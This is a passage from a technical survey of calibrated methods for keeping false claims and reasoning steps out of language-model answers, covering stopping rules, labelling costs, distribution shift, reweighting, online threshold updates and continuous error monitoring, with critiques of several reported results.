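Wang and colleagues therefore offer a second target, keeping all the true steps with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.10, this removed only 4–10% of steps and left an average of about 0.5 false steps per answer. This target suits a solution that someone else will check, but it does not limit errors.

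#### Effects on the final answer

Wang and colleagues also used the threshold to decide where a model should stop and reconsider, and compared this with applying the graph-based filter to a finished solution. The table below shows the shares of right answers implied by their published rates, based on 500 questions in the first row and 50 in each of the others.

| Collection and model | Original answer | With the graph-based filter | With the stopping rule |
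|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 21% | 64% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 46% | 46% | 58% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 66% | 20% | 56% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 16% | 60% |
| MATH, Qwen3-4B | 18% | 14% | 50% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 76% | 40% | 78% |

The stopping rule beat the filter every time and improved on the original answer in five of six cases. The paper reports an average gain of 18.77%, calculated as the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers spoiled. This measure can mislead because the two shares are of different groups of questions. On GSM8K, DeepSeek's model corrected 10 of its 17 wrong answers and spoiled 15 of its 33 right ones. That is a gain of 13 points by the paper's measure, but the model ended with five fewer right answers.

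Wang and colleagues also judged whether an answer was right by comparing it with a reference answer obtained through "randomized rethinking", so the shares of right answers may differ from ordinary accuracy. Their poor results for the graph-based filter conflict with the regeneration test of Rubin-Toles and colleagues, in which coherent filtered text led to fewer errors. Wang and colleagues used much smaller models and different instructions. Either difference could explain the conflict, and no experiment has yet separated the two.

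*Conformal Thinking* (2026) also uses a calibrated stopping rule, but to save computation rather than to keep false steps out of the text. It ends a model's reasoning when the model is confident enough or seems unable to reach a correct answer.

### Computation and labels

The graph-based filter needs eight model calls per problem and at most 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Rubin-Toles and colleagues put the cost at under $0.10 with OpenAI's models and under $0.01 with Llama. Wang and colleagues found that, with Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, their stopping rule used about 1,920 tokens and 62 seconds per question, compared with 2,090 tokens and 68 seconds for the graph-based filter. Emmenegger and colleagues' sampler took about 30 seconds per question to write its 20 answers on a single graphics processor, and GPT-4o then had to score every claim in them.

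The methods differ more in how many labels they need. The graph-based filter worked on MATH with about 50 problems and one label per step, which a person can do in a few days. Emmenegger and colleagues calibrated on 450 MATH problems with 20 solutions each, or 9,000 solutions in all, and the stopping rule needs more labelled solutions to train its network. Few organisations could pay people to check that many, so the sampler's guarantee will usually depend on correctness labels from another model.

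## When the questions or the model change after calibration

The guarantees described so far assume exchangeability, which can fail when a threshold set in January is still in use in June. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that a drastic change in the questions could void their guarantee. Smaller changes can also void it, including changes to the model.

### What can change

- **New topics.** Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, cite research in which the share of user queries about Covid-19 rose and fell sharply during the pandemic.
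- **New phrasing.** Users who used to ask "Who was Ruth Aldane?" may start asking for ten facts about her, which tempts the model to invent the last few.
- **Users who adapt.** Once people learn that a system handles easy questions well, they may bring it harder ones.
- **An updated model.** Both its mistakes and its detector scores can change. Zhou and Cheng, in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, note that guarantees for models that developers keep training on new material have received little attention.
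- **A different claim splitter.** If a new splitter keeps "born in Leeds in 1871" as one claim instead of two, its score has no counterpart in the old calibration set.
- **Misleading inputs.** A web page with the wrong birth year can mislead the model, and also a detector that checks claims against that page.

The mix of questions changes as users bring new topics, phrasing and habits. Statisticians call this covariate shift if each question would still lead to the same answers, with the same scores and the same chance of being true. Updating the model or the splitter breaks that condition, because the same question then produces different claims or scores. Several of the repairs below work only for covariate shift.

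### A new mix of topics

In the earlier example, any-error rates of 5% for well-known subjects and 30% for obscure ones averaged 10%, because 80% of questions were about well-known subjects. If obscure subjects grow to half of all questions, the average becomes

0.50 × 5% + 0.50 × 30% = 17.5%,

although the model, the detector and the threshold are all the same as before. The system meets its 10% target only while obscure subjects make up at most 20% of the questions.

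Setting a separate threshold for each group solves this problem. If the any-error rate is at most 10% in each group, it is also at most 10% in every mix of the two. Cherian and colleagues point out that thresholds fitted to features of the question protect against a wider class of covariate shifts. The guarantee still holds if the new frequency of each question is its old frequency multiplied by some non-negative combination of the features. Going from 80/20 to 50/50 multiplies the frequency of well-known subjects by 0.625 and that of obscure ones by 2.5, so one feature per group is enough.

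Neither method covers a change inside a group. Suppose the obscure people in the calibration set were mostly scientists, and users start asking about obscure medieval clergy instead. If the group's any-error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the overall rate at a 50/50 mix is 15%. A separate threshold for clergy would have prevented this, but somebody would have had to think of it in advance and label enough answers about clergy.

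### Another model's answers

Chen and colleagues tested calibration on answers from a different model. They filtered Qwen3-4B's answers after calibrating on either 50 answers from the same model or the 50 GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected. With GPT-4's answers, the share of error-free texts could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was largest on MATH.

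Some of the small inference models that compare claims with a reference seemed to withstand the change, but they did so by removing many more true claims. They also behaved differently when Chen and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 360M. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector will withstand the change with one model because it did with another.

The labellers and claim splitters in this test changed along with the model, so some of the shortfall may come from those changes. This hardly matters to someone who wants to reuse a public calibration set, since they would face all of these differences at once.

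#### Planted falsehoods

In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones, which they call distractors, but put none in the calibration answers. They had a language model write distractors that resembled its own mistakes, and kept only those that it accepted as something it might have written.

The share of error-free texts fell sharply as the number of distractors grew. Even the lowest rate, 10%, replaces one claim with a falsehood in an answer with ten true claims, and the text fails unless the filter catches it. A very high target brought the share back up, but the filter then removed most of the true claims.

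Chen and colleagues then planted distractors in the calibration answers too, keeping the rate in the test answers at 25%. With a rate of 10% in the calibration answers, the share of error-free texts was far below the target. Rates of 25% and 50% raised it to about the target but left many more answers empty. The ranking rule worked as intended once the calibration answers contained the same kind of errors, but the detector still couldn't tell the planted claims from the true ones, so the only safe threshold removed nearly everything. In practice, nobody knows the rate of such errors in advance.

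### Reweighting the calibration answers

If questions about obscure subjects have become more common since calibration, the calibration answers about those subjects should count for more. Tibshirani and colleagues worked out how to do this in 2019, and *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and its weaknesses.

Let r(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often question x occurs now than it did when the calibration set was collected. Suppose we know the n calibration questions and the new one, but not which of the n + 1 is new. Without a shift, each is equally likely to be the new one, and this is the usual ranking argument. Under covariate shift, the chance that question i is the new one is proportional to its ratio:

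πᵢ = r(xᵢ) / (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(xₙ₊₁)).

As before, V is the score of an answer's highest-scoring false claim. The threshold is the lowest t at which the weights πᵢ of the calibration answers with V above t, plus the new question's weight, total at most α. The new question's weight is included because its V is unknown and could be above any threshold.

Suppose 100 calibration answers include 80 about well-known subjects and 20 about obscure ones, and α = 10%. Nine answers have V above the ordinary threshold, say three well-known and six obscure. If the mix changes to 50/50, the ratio is 0.625 for each well-known answer and 2.5 for each obscure one, so the calibration ratios add up to 100. A new question about an obscure subject brings the total to 102.5, of which at most 10.25 may lie above the threshold. The new question takes up 2.5, leaving 7.75 for the calibration answers. The nine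 answers above the old threshold have ratios that add up to 3 × 0.625 + 6 × 2.5 = 16.9, so the threshold has to rise. It could rise until three well-known and two obscure answers remain above it, with ratios that add up to 6.9.

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σr)²/Σr², which here is 100²/156.25 = 64, so the 100 answers are about as informative as 64 equally weighted ones.

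The method stops being useful for questions that were almost absent before. Suppose one kind of question has grown from one in 1,000 to one in five, a ratio of 200, and the calibration set contains no answers to questions of that kind. The other ratios are then about 0.8 each, and the new question's own weight is 200/280, or 71%. No threshold can bring the total down to 10%, so the system has to withhold everything. This is right, since the calibration set has no evidence about such questions, but it may leave the system answering very little.

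#### Estimating the ratios

In practice the ratios are unknown. The usual way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell new questions from old ones, which doesn't require truth labels for the new questions. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns a question an 80% probability of being new, the estimated ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4. When this probability is close to 100%, small errors in it cause large errors in the ratio, since going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the ratio from 49 to 99.

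Text makes this harder because two prompts can differ in so many ways. *Conformal Policy Control* calls estimating ratios in such settings ill-posed and notes that errors in the estimates void the guarantee. It avoids the problem when the change is a new version of the model, which the developer controls. The method limits how much more probable any output can be under the new version than under the old one, and calibrates that limit directly.

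*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers how a system can guarantee, under covariate shift, that at most a share α of the answers it gives are wrong and that it answers at least a share β of the new questions. The paper proves that if we know only an upper bound on the ratios, no amount of data allows a method to do as well as one that is given them.

The error rate can change without any visible change in the unlabelled questions. Suppose the model gets half of the calibration questions wrong, no question ever recurs, and nothing about the wording separates the half it gets wrong from the half it gets right. The new questions might be like the old ones, or they might all be of the kind the model gets wrong, so that kind would be twice as common as before. The unlabelled questions would look the same in both cases, but the error rate would be 50% in the first and 100%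 in the second.

Liu and colleagues can still give a guarantee if the new questions differ from the old ones only in how common certain groups are, with the groups fixed in advance. Their method uses the ratio of each group's new share to its old share, and it certified far fewer thresholds when these ratios had to be estimated. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the version given the true ratios certified a threshold in 583, and the version using estimates did so in 8. Neither certified a threshold that broke the guarantee. When they calibrated on questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and moved to questions about news articles (NewsQA), their method certified no threshold.

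#### Approximate weights

Other researchers accept an approximate guarantee. Lin and colleagues convert each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then train the classifier on those numbers. They also replace the new question's ratio in the formula with the largest ratio in the calibration set, so that one extreme estimate can't make the threshold useless.

They tested this on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, by calibrating on one of 17 subjects and testing on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. The system showed a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With ordinary calibration, each of the 16 open models fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. Reweighting raised the median for every model but made the sets somewhat larger. Some pairs still missed the target, and free text is harder than a choice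 between six options.

Hu and colleagues applied reweighting to claim filters and kept updating the ratios as questions arrived. Their method runs several estimators at once, which restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 or more questions, and gives more influence to those that have recently done well. Estimators that restart often can follow a sudden change, while those that run longer are steadier. The method doesn't require checking whether the text it showed was true.

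They simulated shifts over 2,000 questions, using medical answers and biographies. The table shows the results for a gradual change, with a target of 90% error-free texts.

| Method | Medical: error-free | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: error-free | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 81.1% | 91% | 88.4% | 78% |
| Question-dependent threshold | 94.0% | 39% | 72.4% | 91% |
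| Updated ratios | 89.5% | 72% | 89.6% | 75% |

The question-dependent threshold from Cherian and colleagues gave far too high an error rate on biographies, perhaps because its features couldn't express the simulated shift. With the updated ratios, the error rate was close to the target on both sets, and also when the mix of questions alternated instead of changing gradually.

In a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues used prompts from real user conversations, calibrating on the earlier half and testing on the later half. The mix of topics changed over the period. Their method missed the target during the first 50 steps, when it had processed few new prompts, and stayed near 90% after about step 150. The single threshold remained below the target throughout.

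Their theorem limits the gap between the average error rate over T questions and α. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to

max{(D/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2)} + n^(−1/2),

where D adds up how much the distribution of questions changes from each step to the next. If the changes die out, the gap shrinks to zero as T and n grow. If the questions keep changing at a constant pace, D grows as fast as T and the limit never shrinks. The theorem also requires that the chance of a claim being true, given the question and the answer, stays the same, so it doesn't cover a model that becomes less accurate on the same questions.

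### Bounds that grow with the distance

A bound can also cover any change in the questions or the model if it loosens as the change grows. The total variation distance between two distributions is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. The any-error rate is the probability of one such event, that the text shown contains a false claim. So if the distance between the distributions of old and new answers is 0.05, an any-error rate of at most 10% before the change is at most 15% after it.

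This bound can be very pessimistic. Changing the mix of topics from 80/20 to 50/50 gives a distance of 0.30, so the bound is 40%, while the actual rate in the example was 17.5%.

In 2023 Barber and colleagues published a version that lets the user give less weight to calibration answers that seem out of date. The user picks a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each answer in advance, and the new question has a weight of 1. The threshold comes from the weighted ranking described above, with these weights in place of the ratios. Then

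any-error rate ≤ α + Σ πᵢdᵢ, where πᵢ = wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all n + 1 values of V changes, in total variation distance, when the values for calibration answer i and the new answer swap places. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero, and equal weights then give the ordinary guarantee.

Suppose a company has 100 labelled answers from its old model and 50 from an updated one, and dᵢ is 0.10 for the old answers and zero for the new ones. With equal weights, the bound exceeds α by 100/151 × 0.10, or 6.6 percentage points. Giving each old answer a weight of 0.2 cuts the excess to 20/71 × 0.10, or 2.8 points. Leaving the old answers out removes the excess, but then only 50 answers determine the threshold.

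The bound assumes nothing about what changed, so it applies to an updated model, unlike reweighting by likelihood ratios. But calculating it requires knowing the distances, and Lin and colleagues point out that estimating those requires truth labels for the new questions. The bound is more useful as a reason to favour recent and similar calibration answers than as a number to promise users. Lin and colleagues extended it to weights that a classifier learns from the prompts, and their guarantee for the MMLU method has this form.

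### Updating the threshold after each answer

If someone finds out soon after release whether each text was right, the system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in 2021 under the name adaptive conformal inference. Applied directly to a threshold t, the idea is

new t = old t + γ(e − α),

where e is 1 if the text just shown contained an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With γ = 0.01 and α = 10%, each error raises the threshold by 0.009 and each question without an error lowers it by 0.001. The two balance when one question in ten ends in an error.

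Adding up the steps over T questions gives

average of e = α + (final t − initial t)/(γT).

Scores lie between 0 and 1, so when t is above 1 the system shows nothing and makes no errors. This keeps t from rising above 1.009. If t starts at 0.50, the average error rate is at most 15.1% over the first 1,000 questions and 10.5% over the first 10,000. These bounds require no assumptions about the questions, the model or the detector.

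However, it limits only the long-run average, so months with few errors can offset a week with many. Withheld answers also count as successes, so the average is a joint error, not a selective error. If the model became wrong about everything, the threshold would stay near its maximum, and the system would answer about one question in ten, always incorrectly. The update also needs a truth label after every released answer. Hu and colleagues consider this unrealistic for factual claims, where feedback is often late or missing, so they estimated ratios instead.

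#### The transfer tests in Kotte's study

Kotte tested fixed and updated thresholds on data sets other than the ones used for calibration. Thresholds for finding names were calibrated on news articles and tested on social media posts or Wikipedia text, while thresholds for short questions were calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions. Repeating this with different models gave 16 transfers, all with a 10% limit on selective error.

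With fixed thresholds, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of the 16 transfers. For example, a threshold set on news articles for Qwen2.5 7B gave an error rate of 46% on social media posts. In the other two transfers, the system answered almost nothing. All the new data sets were very hard for these models, which would have had error rates of 40–84% if they had answered everything. The abstention floor implies that any system that met the limit would have had to decline at least a third of the inputs.

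These thresholds may not have been valid to begin with. In Kotte's main tests, which involved no shift, no threshold for finding names or answering short questions passed at a 10% limit, so a cautious user would not have released anything. The transfers are therefore weak evidence of how a properly certified threshold would perform under a shift.

Kotte reports that online updating also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers, for all seven step sizes tried. But the update in the paper has the wrong sign. It reads

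new t = old t + γ(α − e),

and the system answers when the score is at or above t. An error therefore lowers the threshold, and the system answers more. The sign would be right for a rule that adjusts the allowed error level, where a lower level means more caution, but here it makes matters worse with each mistake. The text repeats the same direction in words, and the appendix describes the formula as the implemented update.

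The results suggest that the code did contain this mistake. On social media posts, Qwen2.5 3B declined only 1% of 1,287 inputs while its error was 53%. With the correct sign, the threshold would have risen by about 0.004 per input and crossed the whole range of scores within a few hundred inputs. Larger steps also led to less abstention, 26% on average against 59% for the smallest step, although in a working update they would have raised the threshold faster. So the study gives no evidence about how well online updating works on such transfers. Its more favourable results for gradual change, where updating reduced the number of settings with violations from 15 out of 25 to one, also need repeating before anyone relies on them.

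### Monitoring every output

A guarantee on the long-run average error rate is of little use to a hospital whose contract limits errors at all times. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that runs its own model and retrains it every week. At most 5% of the outputs it releases may fail an automatic check of doses, contraindications and citations. The check covers every output, including those the system withholds.

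The method continuously runs the betting test from the section on thresholds, with a separate gambler for each of 15 thresholds. Each gambler bets that, among the outputs that pass its threshold, fewer than 5% fail the check. The limit δ on the chance of a false pass holds however long the test runs, so the hospital can look at the result after every output. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose gambler has won enough, and releases nothing if no gambler has.

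With 15 gamblers sharing δ = 10%, each needs to multiply its money by about 247, compared with 10 in the earlier test of one threshold. At a 5% limit, reaching 247 takes more than 200 successful outputs in a row, even at the largest bet the method allows, so the hospital has to wait before releasing anything.

By the theorem, with high probability and at every moment, selective error is at most the sum of α, an allowance for drift, and a term that shrinks roughly like 1/√N, where N is the number of outputs released. The bound is therefore loose at first. The theorem requires that riskier outputs have worse scores and that the model doesn't deteriorate too quickly while a threshold is in use.

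The method never exceeded its limit in 480 runs on eight benchmarks in fields such as medicine, finance and law. At one chosen limit per benchmark, between 5% and 25%, it released 29–72% of outputs. It also stayed within its limits in five tests where the model was actually retrained between rounds, over 10,300 rounds in total. It released at least half of the outputs in those tests, but the limits were loose, from 15% to 40%.

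Khosravi and Huo then reordered the questions in two of the benchmarks by detector score to imitate extreme shifts. They tested 16 such settings, with ten runs each.

| Method | Settings with a violation | Settings where it released nothing | Average final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 | 3.2% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 9 | 4.2% |
| Learn then Test | 4 | 10 | 6.8% |
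| Adaptive conformal inference | 15 | 0 | 13.7% |
| Releasing everything | 16 | 0 | 25.3% |

The table shows that the method released nothing in nine of the 16 shifted settings. This contradicts the second half of the abstract's claim that the method is the only one of ten that, in every setting, keeps within the limit and avoids refusing outright. Adaptive conformal inference almost halved the error compared with releasing everything, but it exceeded the limit at some point in nearly every setting, as expected of a method that controls only long-run averages.

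Kotte built a similar monitor and reports no violations in the 16 transfers. The monitor avoided violations by declining essentially every input. It was useful on easier tasks. With a 40% limit, for example, it had no violations and answered 56% of the social media inputs for one model that had failed under a fixed threshold.

#### Labels for withheld answers

Kotte argues that such a monitor needs labels for withheld answers as well as for those it shows. The proof uses an adversary who makes the first answer shown wrong, so the error rate among shown answers is 100% at that moment. But labels for withheld answers don't stop this adversary, who can supply good answers until the monitor starts to show them, then immediately supply a bad one.

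Those labels do make it possible to test a threshold before using it. Kotte's theorem for the monitor limits the average risk, so far, of all answers that scored above the threshold, though the system may have withheld most of them. It doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be like the previous ones. Khosravi and Huo's allowance for drift deals with the same problem by assuming that changes are gradual or rare.

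This all requires an automatic check that is correct and easy to run. One can write such a check for arithmetic or citation format, but not for most claims in a biography of Ruth Aldane. Khosravi and Huo leave unreliable checks, such as another language model's judgement, to later work.

### Noticing a change with few labels

A company can detect some changes without truth labels. If it counts topics and finds that obscure subjects have grown from 20% to 50% of questions, it can use the old rates for each group to predict an any-error rate of 17.5%. It can also train a classifier, like the one Lin and colleagues use to estimate ratios, to distinguish June's prompts from January's. If the classifier does much better than chance, the questions have changed and the old threshold needs checking. The tests for unfamiliar inputs mentioned earlier make a similar check on one question at a time.

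A difference in the prompts doesn't necessarily affect the error rate, though. Lin and colleagues' bound depends on how far the scores of the calibration answers and the new answer differ, and prompts on different subjects can have similar scores. It is more dangerous to assume that the error rate is the same because the prompts haven't changed. An updated model can make more errors on the same questions, and comparing the prompts won't reveal this. The detector scores may change, but higher scores could mean that the model has become more accurate or merely more confident.

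Finding out which requires labels, but only for answers that users have seen. Kotte describes a betting test in which the gambler bets that the error rate among these answers is above α. With α = 10% and a fixed stake, each wrong answer might multiply the money by 1.9 and each right one by 0.9. As in the earlier test, a tenfold gain signals that the error rate is above α, with at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. The money grows tenfold after about 20 labelled answers if the error rate is 30%, and after about 90 if it is 17.5%.

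The gambler loses money while the system is working well, so after months of testing he may have almost none left when the error rate rises. The company should start a new test regularly, say every month, and divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the tests. It should also start a new test whenever it updates the model, and withhold more text until it has labelled enough of the new model's answers to calibrate again.
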